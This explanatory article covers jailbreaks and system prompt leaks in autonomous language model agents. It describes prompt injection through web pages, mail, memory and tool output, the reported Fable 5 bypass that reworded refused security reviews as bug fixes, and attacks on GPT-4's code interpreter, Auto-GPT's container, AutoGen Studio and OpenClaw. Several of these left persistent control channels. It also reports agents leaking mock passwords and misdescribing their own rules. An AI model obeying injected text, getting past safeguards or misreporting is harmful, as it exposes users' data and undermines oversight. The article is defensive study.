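# Jailbreaks and system prompt leaks in autonomous language model agents

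## From language model to autonomous agent

An autonomous agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. People use agents to write code, search the web and handle email, often without watching each step. Research on agent security often focuses on jailbreaks and system prompt leaks. A jailbreak is input that makes a model or agent do what its safety policy forbids. A system prompt leak reveals the developer's instructions for the model to someone who was not meant to see them. Both problems also occur in chatbots, but agents change them because they take in text from many more sources and software acts on their output.

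### What a model does, and how it learns to refuse

A language model takes in a text and continues it. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in the model's vocabulary. The model computes the probability of every possible next token, given the tokens so far. The software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again. In a chatbot, the text by convention opens with instructions, followed by the user's question, and the model's continuation is the answer. As David C wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, the model only predicts the next token and does not distinguish instructions from data.

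The opening instructions are called the system prompt. The developer who builds a product on the model writes them, and users usually do not see them. They might give the product a name or restrict it to questions about train tickets. The model receives them as labelled text in the same input as everything else. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding agent, lists four such labels, or roles, from highest to lowest priority: system, developer, user and assistant. The assistant role marks the model's own earlier output.

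The labels affect a model's behavior because of its training. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, is built around what OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls a chain of command, a framework for deciding which instructions apply. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), under the October 2026 revision OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within what the developers allow.

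Refusal, in which a model declines a request it classifies as harmful, also comes from training. After its first training, on huge amounts of text, a model will continue a harmful request much as it continues any other. Developers then train it further to decline. One method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the training makes answers like the preferred ones more probable. *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) presented OpenAI's written guidelines for the people who train models this way. OpenAI announced the 2025 version in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* and intended it to cover every reason a model should refuse a user or a developer.

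This kind of training makes some answers more likely and others less likely, but it doesn't add a check that must run before an answer appears, though companies do put separate filters around models. In their survey *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) classify 116 jailbreak attacks and 63 defences. They report that current models often resist plain harmful requests better than earlier ones did, but carefully built prompts still get past them.

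### The loop

A language model can write an email but needs other software to send it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, states in its developer guide *How tool use works* that the model "never runs anything on its own". The model outputs a structured request, and software called the scaffold acts on it. The scaffold also builds the model's input, runs its tool calls, stores its memory and repeats the loop.

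At the start of each pass through the loop, the scaffold joins the system prompt, descriptions of the available tools, the user's goal, any notes saved from earlier sessions and the results of earlier actions into one text. Bolin shows that in Codex, the input opens with a system message from OpenAI's server, the tool definitions and a set of model-specific instructions. These are followed by a message about file and network permissions, optional instructions from the developer, further instructions that the scaffold gathers from several sources, a note giving the current folder and command shell, and finally the user's request.

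The input describes each tool in a schema. Anthropic's *Define tools* requires a schema to include a name, a plain-language description of what the tool does and when to use it, and a machine-readable list of its arguments. Anthropic advises writing at least three or four sentences of description per tool, and considers this by far the most important factor in how well the model uses the tool. Its interface merges the tool definitions with the developer's instructions into a single system prompt, so whoever writes a tool's description is writing part of the same prompt as the developer's rules. The model never receives the tool's code. It receives only the description and, later, the result, so it cannot independently check whether the tool's behavior matches its description.

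The model then outputs either plain text for the user or a tool call, which is a small block of structured text containing a tool's name and values for its arguments. For a tool call, the scaffold runs the operation, appends the call and its result to the text, and sends the whole text back to the model, which keeps nothing between calls. This loop repeats until the model gives a final answer instead of calling a tool, the output reaches a length limit, or the model refuses, which Anthropic lists as an ordinary reason for a loop to end. The model can refuse on any pass, but a refusal does not undo operations the scaffold has already run.

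The text grows with every pass. Every model has a context window, which limits the total number of tokens in its input and output. Bolin notes that an agent might exhaust this window by making hundreds of tool calls for one request. Codex then compacts the conversation by replacing the accumulated text with a shorter substitute.

Developers also call the scaffold a harness. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes a narrower use, in which the scaffold is what developers assemble before the model runs and the harness is the software that runs it. The paper adds that this distinction does not hold in practice because the harness keeps rebuilding the scaffold's contents during the run. In the broader sense, "scaffold" covers both. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists what this broader scaffold controls, including what the model sees, which tools it may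 call, where state is stored and when the run may stop.

### Auto-GPT

Auto-GPT made this design famous. Toran Bruce Richards released it on 30 March 2023, weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The user gave the agent a name, a role and some goals. The scaffold inserted these into a fixed prompt and sent it to GPT-4 to get the next action.

In *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt* (2023), a developer on OpenAI's forum analysed the prompt and ran it by hand, pasting it into GPT-4, doing the scaffold's job and feeding the results back. The example agent had one goal, to write a short story about flowers. After the goal, the prompt listed constraints (a short memory, no help from the user, no commands except those listed), twenty numbered commands, resources and some advice on self-criticism. The commands included searching Google, writing files, running Python programs and sending a tweet. The prompt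 ended with a template in JSON, a standard notation for structured data, and the model had to answer in that form. The template had one part for the model's thoughts, with separate fields for reasoning, plan, criticism and a summary to speak aloud, and another for a single command and its arguments.

On the first pass, GPT-4 filled in the template and requested a search on types of flowers and their meanings. It also planned to send the finished story to the user "via tweet". The prompt offered a command for tweeting, but nobody had asked the model to publish the story.

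The next command started a second agent, an "Idea Generator", to think up stories. This was an early subagent, a separate model instance to which an agent hands part of a task. Auto-GPT did not pass the search results to the subagent, so it would have had only the short prompt that the first agent wrote. The developer fixed this by adding a field for memory, but came to doubt that subagents were worth having, since the first model could have made the same decisions itself.

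Auto-GPT's users decided how closely to supervise it. *Hacking Auto-GPT and escaping its docker container* (2023), by the security firm Positive Security, explains that by default the program showed each planned command and waited for approval. In "continuous mode" it ran whatever the model proposed. Its developers described this setting on PyPI's *Auto-GPT* page as potentially dangerous and not recommended. Positive Security also found ways around the approval step.

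The agents of 2026 run the same loop with more components. Auto-GPT relied on prose instructions to make a general chat model keep to a format, whereas Anthropic now trains its models on thousands of successful runs with the exact schemas of common tools, such as the one for shell commands. Subagents are still used despite early doubts. The scaffold in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a test of agents, gives the model tools to start, list, wait for and stop subagents. *SkVM* (2026) notes that some scaffolds let subagents work in parallel while others allow only one step at a time. Users can also install skills, reusable sets of instructions for a particular kind of job, which the scaffold loads into the model's input. Long tasks, saved memory and skills all increase the number of people whose words end up in that input.

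### An agent that reads mail and books a meeting

Suppose Hannah, who manages an office building, tells her agent to go through this morning's mail and book the meeting that Peter Novak, a roofer at another firm, wants. The agent has tools for reading mail, reading the calendar, creating events and sending mail, though it doesn't need to send mail for this job.

On the first pass, the model's input contains the system prompt, the tool schemas, a saved note about Hannah's habits and her request. The model outputs a call to the mail-reading tool, requesting unread messages since midnight. The scaffold fetches three messages and appends them to the input: a trade newsletter, a short message from a colleague, and Peter's message, in which he asks for half an hour on Tuesday or Wednesday to talk about the roof.

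The scaffold sends everything again, and on the second pass the model calls the calendar tool for those two days. The tool returns entries showing that Tuesday is full and Wednesday afternoon is free. On the third pass the model calls the tool that creates events, setting the time to Wednesday at two o'clock and listing Peter as the guest. The calendar service stores the event, emails Peter an invitation and returns a confirmation. When the scaffold queries the model once more, the model writes a plain sentence telling Hannah the time. This output contains no tool call, so the loop ends.

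| Text in the model's input | Who wrote it | When it entered |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt, with a rule to ask Hannah before forwarding any mail | The developer of the agent | Before the first pass |
| Tool schemas | The developer, or an outside supplier of tools | Before the first pass |
| Saved note: no meetings before ten | The model, in an earlier session | Before the first pass |
| The request | Hannah | Before the first pass |
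| Call to read mail | The model | First pass |
| Three messages | A publisher, a colleague and Peter | First pass |
| Call to read the calendar | The model | Second pass |
| Calendar entries | Hannah, and anyone whose invitation she has accepted | Second pass |
| Call to create the event | The model | Third pass |
| Confirmation | The calendar service's software | Third pass |

Hannah wrote one sentence of this and perhaps a few calendar entries. Anyone who knows her address could have added to the sixth row.

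### One sequence of text, and output that acts

The model receives only the left-hand column of that table, as one sequence of tokens. Only role labels and formatting show where each piece came from, and they can be coarse. In the loop that Anthropic documents, the scaffold returns tool results inside a message with the user's role, so Peter's email would arrive under the same role as Hannah's request, in a block marked as a tool result. Developers can train a model to favour instructions over anything in the data that looks like one, and can mark the data more clearly. David C describes such measures as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks it, and warns that current models enforce no security boundary between the two inside a prompt. How often models follow the wrong text has to be measured by experiment.

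An agent's output acts on the world directly. A person still has to read a chatbot's harmful output and act on it, whereas a call from Hannah's agent sends an invitation without that step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual division of labour, in which the scaffold dispatches the model's calls without evaluating them, though it can limit what they touch. For systems built this way, David C puts the possible damage at the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. In Hannah's case, that attacker could read her mail and send more of it in her name.

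Actions also complicate the attack success rate, the figure that most experiments on such attacks report. This is the share of attempts in which an attack gets the forbidden result, and each study defines that result for itself. Suppose researchers try an attack on Hannah's agent 200 times. The agent forwards a private message to a stranger in 60 runs, but its final answer to Hannah contains something improper in only 10. The attack success rate is 30% if the researchers count actions and 5% if they count only final answers. Mia and colleagues encountered this problem when they ran nine jailbreak attacks against agents built on two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A low rate in the final responses could hide unsafe planning, memory and tool use earlier in the run. The flaw in the measurement does not depend on model size, although results from models this small are weak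 evidence of how often the problem occurs with the largest ones.

The number of tries also matters. An attack that works 5% of the time has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. Real attempts on one model are rarely fully independent, so the true figure may be lower. Still, a study that counts single attempts and one that gives the attacker ten could report success rates that differ eightfold for the same attack on the same agent.

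## What counts as a jailbreak of an agent

An attack success rate also depends on which attacks a study includes. Writers often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably. Willison (2024), the programmer who coined "prompt injection", objected to this in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. He defines prompt injection as an attack that requires untrusted input to be joined to a developer's trusted prompt, and jailbreaking as an attempt to subvert the safety filters built into the model. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces these definitions.

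A jailbreak is any input that makes an agent break its safety policy, whether it comes from the agent's own user or someone else. A prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that the model follows as if its developer or user had written it, whether or not the result breaks a rule. A single email can be both a jailbreak and a prompt injection. A system prompt leak is a possible result of either, but a developer's carelessness can also cause one.

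### The way in and the objective

In their survey, Mia and colleagues separate how an attack enters an agent from what the attacker wants. An attack can enter through the user's prompt, retrieved content, memory, tool output or a message from another agent. The attacker may want to bypass a safety policy, hijack the agent's goal, steal data or trigger an unauthorised action. They count an injection as a jailbreak only if it bypasses an explicit safety policy, set for the model or the agent, and so leads the agent to generate, reason about, store or do something prohibited. They exclude injections that merely divert an authorised task.

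The table applies this definition to Hannah's mail agent, whose system prompt contains a rule to ask her before forwarding any mail.

| Way in | Objective | What happens | Injection? | Jailbreak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | Policy bypass | The agent refuses to write a threatening letter to a tenant, then writes it when Hannah calls it a scene for a play | No | Yes |
| Retrieved content | Hijacked goal | Text in the newsletter makes the agent book the publisher's sales call in place of Peter's meeting | Yes | No, because no rule covers whom it may book |
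| Retrieved content | Stolen data | Text in an email makes the agent forward Hannah's private mail to a stranger without asking her | Yes | Yes, because it breaks the forwarding rule |
| Memory | Unauthorised action | An earlier email planted a saved note that Hannah agrees to all forwarding, and a week later the agent forwards a lease without asking | Yes | Yes, for the same reason |
| Tool output | Unauthorised action | Text in the calendar's confirmation makes the agent delete Thursday's events | Yes | Only if a safety rule covers deletion |
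| Another agent | Stolen data | Peter's scheduling agent says Hannah has agreed to share the tenants' phone numbers, and her agent sends them | Yes | Only if a safety rule covers phone numbers |
| User's prompt | System prompt leak | A colleague at Hannah's desk talks the agent into printing its system prompt | No | Only if a safety policy protects the prompt |

Hannah is the attacker in the first row and the victim in the five injection rows. The last column depends heavily on what the developer wrote. Without the forwarding rule, the stranger in the third row would still have Hannah's mail, but the attack would count as a jailbreak only if the model's own policy forbade it. A survey needs a limit of this kind, but when comparing two agents, a lower count of jailbreaks might mean only that one developer wrote fewer rules.

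Whether a system prompt leak counts as a jailbreak also depends on who is judging. In its account of Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic puts techniques that make Claude reveal its system prompt entirely out of scope. It does not consider them a cybersecurity risk, does not intend to prevent them, and publishes its system prompts itself. A company that builds a product on Claude and wants to keep its own instructions private might well disagree.

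### Answers, intermediate steps and actions

Suppose an email contains text designed to make the agent send Hannah's tenants a false demand for money. In one run, the agent includes the demand in its final message to Hannah. This is an unsafe final answer, but a person would still have to send the demand to the tenants. In another run, the agent drafts the demand or saves a note to send it later, then ends with a harmless summary of the morning's mail. This run has an unsafe intermediate step but a safe final answer. In a third run, the agent emails the demand to the tenants. This is an executed harmful action, whatever the agent then tells Hannah.

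Mia and colleagues call the first case a final-response jailbreak and the other two "component-level unsafe behavior". The distinction is useful because an unsafe plan that the scaffold never carries out harms nobody, while Hannah cannot recall an email her tenants have read. A saved note falls between the two, since it does nothing at first but the scaffold will load it into the model's input in later sessions, when the email that led to it may no longer be there.

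### Harm without a trick

An agent may do something harmful just because a user asked. If Hannah openly requests the threatening letter and the agent writes it, she has not bypassed anything. Most researchers would call this a failure to refuse, although a literal reading of the definition would make her request a jailbreak if the model's policy forbids the letter. Mia and colleagues measure safety against plain harmful prompts separately from robustness to jailbreaks, and the gap can be large. Their agent built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct helped with 2.5% of plainly worded harmful prompts but, on a different set of requests, with 34% on average under nine attacks.

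A practical test for a jailbreak is to make the request plainly first. If the agent refuses, then complies when someone rewords or disguises the request, the new wording caused it to comply. If it complies with the plain request, it needs better training or tighter permissions, and studying clever prompts will explain little. A false role, such as a spy posing as a security tester, still counts as a jailbreak even if every request reads like ordinary work.

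The test becomes difficult when the second wording is also an honest request that many people make every day.

### The Fable 5 case

In June 2026 the US government restricted access to two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, because of a reported jailbreak, and the people involved disagreed about whether it was one. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model, which was better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and outputs and block those that look dangerous. Only these safeguards prevented ordinary customers from using the abilities of Mythos 5.

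Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 on open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Anthropic sent their report to Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, who described the method in the firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The model refused when asked to review the code for security issues, but fixed the code when asked to do that instead. Through several manual steps, the researchers turned its output into scripts that test the repairs. Anthropic adds that in one case the model produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

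Herrera and Nolan report in *The week that changed AI* (2026) that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June during a call on another matter, and they referred him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Accounts of the next day differ. An official told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat.

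Shortly after five, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so that night it shut both models off for everyone.

#### The government's reasons

According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a provision on military-intelligence uses in a handful of countries, including Russia and China, but did not specify which of those uses the models made possible. Officials and advisers gave fuller reasons elsewhere. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that a trusted partner had broken the guardrails separating Fable from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos. By his account in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026),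 the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted reluctantly when Amodei refused. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon can hardly be minor.

This also explains why the government left competing models alone. An administration official told Axios that other models did not pass the bar Mythos had set, so officials did not consider them national security threats. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) quotes him denying that it was "based on a phone call". He also said other departments had not formally reviewed the order and did not have to.

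The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the export limits. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a suspicion that an organisation in China had gained access to Mythos and might try to copy it. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. Senator Mark Warner, in remarks that CyberScoop published, pointed to the administration's open hostility to Anthropic and questioned whether security concerns were driving the decision at all.

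#### Narrow, or no jailbreak at all

Anthropic answered that the bypass was narrow and non-universal. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) defines a universal jailbreak as a method that very broadly bypasses a model's safeguards and unlocks a wide range of cyber capabilities. The company, the US and British governments and outside firms had spent thousands of hours looking for one before the launch and found none, though Anthropic expected that someone eventually would. It also argued that every safeguard in the industry can be bypassed in narrow ways, so a rule that one such bypass justifies a recall would stop nearly all new releases.

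Later in June, Anthropic tried the same tasks on weaker models and found that several, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the flaws in Amazon's report. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit.

Anthropic explained the result with what it calls a safety margin. Its classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier release. A minor jailbreak gets a request through the margin but doesn't unlock any dangerous behavior. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behavior, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic classed Amazon's technique as minor, accepting that the researchers had bypassed a safeguard but denying that they had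 obtained what it was meant to block.

Moussouris went further and denied that there had been a bypass. In Luta Security's post, she wrote that defenders have to be able to ask a model to fix the bugs in a file, explain why a fix matters and write tests for it. She argued that the requests succeeded because they were defensive, and that Anthropic could not remove the ability behind them without making Fable worse at repairing software. Willison (2026) agreed, noting that coding models exist to fix bugs and that security flaws are the most important bugs. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls.

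The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that this particular output gave attackers little, but it is weaker evidence about the barrier around Mythos. Amazon's researchers used catalogued and planted flaws, and if Haiku can exploit one of them, the test was too easy to show what only Fable could do. Moussouris mentions no attempt to send the same request with code whose flaws no other model could find. If that had worked, Sacks would have had a strong case. He instead inferred a serious breach from an easy example, while Anthropic's figures covered only the examples in the report. Moussouris had read the evidence herself, but Anthropic had chosen her, and she believed no other outside expert had read it.

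#### How access came back

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend. A US official told Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) that the company arrived wanting to show it had already solved the problem. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency judged its changes inadequate and asked for more. (According to Anthropic, the same centre tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.)

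On 26 June, a second letter from Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, the scaffold notifies the user and passes the request to the weaker Opus 4.8. The company acknowledged that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reported that the model solved 54.8% of tasks on APEX-SWE, a software engineering test. That was about ten percentage points fewer than in June, but still more than Opus 4.8's 45.3%. Moussouris had predicted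 this kind of loss, and in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* she complained that most organisations that need help with defence will never qualify for Mythos.

### Why dual use keeps the boundary in dispute

Under the definition in Mia and colleagues' survey, whether Amazon's researchers jailbroke Fable 5 depends on what Anthropic's policy forbade. After the model returned, Anthropic published a detailed list that divides cybersecurity work into four classes.

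| Class | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
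| Benign | Debugging, fixing simple or already identified flaws | Allow |

"Dual use" means that the same work serves attackers and defenders. By this list, repairing a catalogued flaw is benign, so a user who gets Fable to do it has broken no rule, even if the classifier would have stopped a different wording of the request. But Anthropic classes exploit development as high-risk and blocks models from generating exploits automatically, so on a strict reading the single exploit was the product of a jailbreak, although Haiku could have written it too.

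Even an exploit can have a legitimate use. A programmer may check a repair on their own copy of the software by writing a test that triggers the flaw in the old code but not in the new. That test contains much of what an attacker needs, and running it against a stranger's server could be the start of an attack. Anthropic accepts that the difference between legitimate and harmful high-risk work lies in who is doing it and with what authorisation, but a model usually has only the user's word for either.

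The instruction to fix a file can also belong to more than one class. A model has to find an unknown flaw before it can repair it, and finding it is low-risk or high-risk depending on whether other models could have found it. Neither the user nor a classifier reading the request can determine this in advance. Classifying the request is harder when an agent does the work. Amazon's researchers needed several manual steps to get from the model's repairs to working scripts, and nobody has reported that they attacked anyone's system. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model could request many of those steps itself and the scaffold could run them, so a request to fix a file might produce a working exploit as an intermediate step while the final answer lists only the repairs.

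Anthropic has proposed grading jailbreaks by severity, which would let people who disagree about what counts as a jailbreak still debate how serious one is. Its draft scale runs from CJS-0 (information only) to CJS-4 (critical). The grade combines how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily it can be turned into an attack, and how easily someone could discover it. If a jailbreak scores zero on the first factor, grading stops. Based on Anthropic's own tests, Amazon's technique would probably rate at or near CJS-0. An official worried about the barrier around Mythos could object that the scale measures only what a technique has produced so far, although the draft lets graders raise a score they think understates the risk.

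The grade also changes with time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find it that month, before any other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every security scanner detects the flaw. Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, they are also working on a standard definition of "universal jailbreak", the term Anthropic had relied on to defend Fable 5.

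## Rules written in a prompt and limits enforced by software

The rule that Hannah's agent must ask her before forwarding mail is only text in its system prompt. The rule makes the agent less likely to forward mail without asking, but the scaffold doesn't check forwarding calls against it.

A security boundary is a limit that software or hardware enforces whatever the model outputs. Hannah's developer could connect the agent to her mail through an account that can read messages but can't send them. The mail server would then reject every request to forward a message, however many times the model tried. Or the scaffold could hold each outgoing message until Hannah approves it on a screen that the model can't alter.

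A software limit blocks only the route it was built for. Even if Hannah's agent has no permission to send mail, it can still create calendar events, and the calendar service emails every guest. Private text in an event's description would reach a stranger on the guest list. The developer would also have to limit whom the agent can invite.

The classifiers around Fable 5 are harder to categorize because they resemble both software limits and rules in a prompt. They run outside the model, which can't switch them off, but each decision is a statistical guess, so someone may find a wording that gets past them.

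### The argument for limits outside the model

The argument for security boundaries assumes that models usually, but not always, follow written rules, and that a scaffold lets a model's output have real effects. If both are true, something other than the model has to enforce any rule that must hold every time.

Recent evidence supports the first premise. The Hacker News (2026) describes a test by the security firm Varonis of an agent built on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers. Varonis gave the agent a Gmail inbox full of realistic but invented business mail and ran four phishing simulations on Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. The agent failed both tests that involved stealing data. In one, a message signed with a team leader's name came from an outside address and asked for access during a supposed emergency. The agent found mock passwords and keys and sent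 them in plain text.

Many people would fall for that message too, and four simulations are too few to give a reliable failure rate. Newer models may do better, but attackers can keep trying, and once a message works they can send it to everyone. In their security guide, OpenClaw's maintainers call rules in the system prompt "soft guidance only" and leave hard enforcement to tool permissions, command approval, isolation, and lists of who may contact the agent.

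The second premise is true of some agents but barely true of others. An agent that can only run programs on an empty, disconnected machine can do little harm. When OpenClaw runs on a user's own computer, it executes commands without asking by default, so a bad decision by the model can affect anything the user's account can access.

Even if both premises are granted, the conclusion only covers rules that must never fail. A rule about tone can fail now and then without much harm. Software also can't enforce every rule as written. "Forward only what Hannah would be happy to share" takes judgement, and a developer who wants certainty has to replace it with something cruder, such as banning forwarding or asking Hannah each time. The software that enforces a limit can also have flaws.

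### Six rules in GPT-4's code interpreter

In May 2023, OpenAI was offering some users code interpreter, a tool that let GPT-4 write Python programs and run them on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that software isolates from others. *Jailbreaking GPT-4′s code interpreter*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes about 20 hours spent looking for ways past the tool's limits. The author said they knew little about cybersecurity and got much of their advice from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

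When asked, GPT-4 reliably listed a set of rules, and it mostly refused requests that went against them. The post reports ways around six of them. The rules it listed allowed it to read, write and delete files only in designated folders, but the author got it to read almost any file on the machine and to write and delete files elsewhere. They also prohibited system commands and capped computing resources, but GPT-4 ran harmless commands and wrote more than 80 gigabytes of files within minutes. Each conversation was supposedly isolated, yet a file saved in one turned up in another. The author took this as evidence that OpenAI's security could not stop a moderately determined tester, and that even weak models are very hard to hold to any rule.

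A commenter who said they had helped build the feature replied that neither the Python interpreter nor the model was "intended to provide any security boundaries." According to the commenter, the machine held nothing private, and users were meant to see and run code on it, as they would on a computer rented from a cloud company. Some of the restrictions in GPT-4's answers were there to guide the model and stop it from damaging its own workspace, while others were unwanted behaviour that OpenAI was trying to remove. A note that OpenAI had left on the machine for curious users supports this account: "it's expected that you can see and modify files on this system".

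Another commenter objected that GPT-4 could not be relied on to report its own rules, and that it had probably invented them in answer to the author's questions unless they were in its prompt. The author conceded that they had never seen the prompt and expected at least a third of the claimed rules, or two of the six, to be invented, though nobody can say which ones.

The post shows that GPT-4 described its own abilities badly, but not that it broke six of OpenAI's rules. The evidence for the bad descriptions is direct, because readers could inspect the programs and their output. For instance, GPT-4 insisted that the machine ignored a standard instruction to pause a program. When the pause worked, GPT-4 blamed an error until the author ran an experiment that showed otherwise. The post also shows that a small change of wording could turn a refusal into compliance, even if no real rule was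 behind the refusal. GPT-4 sometimes refused to list files, then listed them when the author named a folder.

The software limits had mixed results. OpenAI had removed a common network command from the machine, but a Python library could do the same job. OpenAI also stopped each program after 120 seconds, so the author ran several in a row. The block on internet access, the limit that the developer described as protecting other people, held throughout 20 hours of work by an amateur. That is weak evidence of whether it would stop an expert. The developer said the file's crossing between conversations was a bit surprising but harmless, since each user had only one machine and the overlap exposed nothing to anyone else.

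One reply accused OpenAI of lying to the model in a token effort to discourage heavy use, and then defended the practice. Such a rule serves its purpose even if it sometimes fails, as long as a user with full control of the machine can do no harm. OpenAI could tolerate unreliable rules because it had given the model little access, which fits the argument for limits outside the model.

### Auto-GPT's container

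In June 2023 Positive Security asked Auto-GPT, an agent that people could run on their own computers, to summarise a web page that the firm controlled. Text on the page led the agent to write a program and run it. After the firm had refined the text for about a day, the attack worked more than 90% of the time. Several limits in the scaffold should have contained the program.

| Part that failed | What it exposed | Fixed? |
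|---|---|---|
| The model, which followed text from a web page | Whatever a program run by the agent could reach | No, in any version |
| The approval screen, which displayed the model's text alongside the scaffold's own messages | A user might approve commands because of a forged message | Yes, in version 0.4.3 |
| The container, in copies that users built from the project's public code | The host computer, after a restart | Yes, in version 0.4.3 |
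| The folder limit on a new command, when Auto-GPT ran without a container | The host computer, after a restart | Yes, in version 0.4.3 |
| The list of permitted shell commands | Commands outside the list | No, but the feature was off by default |

A container, an isolated environment with its own files, normally counts as a security boundary. In the copies that failed, the container could write to the file that held its own start-up settings. A malicious program could change those settings and shut Auto-GPT down, and the next start would expose the host. The version without a container had a similar flaw that let a program overwrite part of Auto-GPT itself. Before that flaw appeared, running Auto-GPT directly on the host was in one way safer, because the scaffold ran the agent's programs in a clean container that couldn't read the user's OpenAI key.

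The attack still needed the user's permission, unless the user had switched approval off. Positive Security tried to forge a convincing message but could only turn some text green. A simpler weakness was that users could approve several commands in advance. They might do this after reading the agent's plan, even though nothing forced the model to follow it.

The firm reported its first findings on 14 June. The project had repaired the container and the approval screen by 28 June, when it released version 0.4.3. But the researchers saw no reliable way to stop the model from following instructions in text it had been asked to summarise.

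### AutoGen Studio's local connection

In June 2026 Microsoft's security researchers disclosed an attack on AutoGen Studio, an interface in which developers build and test agents with AutoGen, a framework from Microsoft Research. A web page could start any program on the developer's computer, with the developer's permissions, as soon as an agent on that computer opened the page (Microsoft, 2026). The attack didn't depend on the model obeying anything hidden in the page. In the demonstration, a user asked an agent to summarise a page, and the calculator opened on the desktop.

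Three weaknesses in the scaffold combined to allow this. AutoGen Studio accepted connections to its tool controls only from the same computer, which blocks a hostile page in a remote browser but not one in a browser run by a local agent. The login check skipped those connections because its designers expected another part of the program to check them, but that part never did. AutoGen Studio also ran any command the connection supplied, without checking it against a list of permitted programs.

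A model that never followed injected instructions would have been just as exposed, because its task was to open the page. The check on where connections came from was sound for a person using a browser, but it failed here because the agent's browser ran inside the trusted area.

The maintainers restored the login check and changed the program so that a connection can no longer supply its own command. According to Microsoft, the vulnerable part was never included in a release on PyPI, the site from which most people install Python software. The flaw exposed only developers who built AutoGen Studio from its main public code after that part was added and before it was fixed. Microsoft still advises against running an agent that browses untrusted pages on the same machine as AutoGen Studio.

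### OpenClaw's open defaults

OpenClaw, which Peter Steinberger released in late 2025, reached far more people. It connects a model to a user's files, command line and messaging apps. In February 2026, McCauley, Schulz and colleagues published an attack on it for the security firm HiddenLayer in *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw*. They asked the agent to summarise a web page, and text in the page made it download and run a script. OpenClaw ran the command directly on the host without asking the user for approval.

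The script then added instructions to a file in the agent's workspace. OpenClaw builds part of its system prompt from such files at the start of each session, and it carries out the tasks in this one every 30 minutes. The agent then kept checking the researchers' server for new instructions. If the user started a new session, OpenClaw would load the attacker's text into the system prompt again, where the developer's rules normally go. Zenity's *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?* describes a second team's attack that also created a control channel that stayed open after the original task ended.

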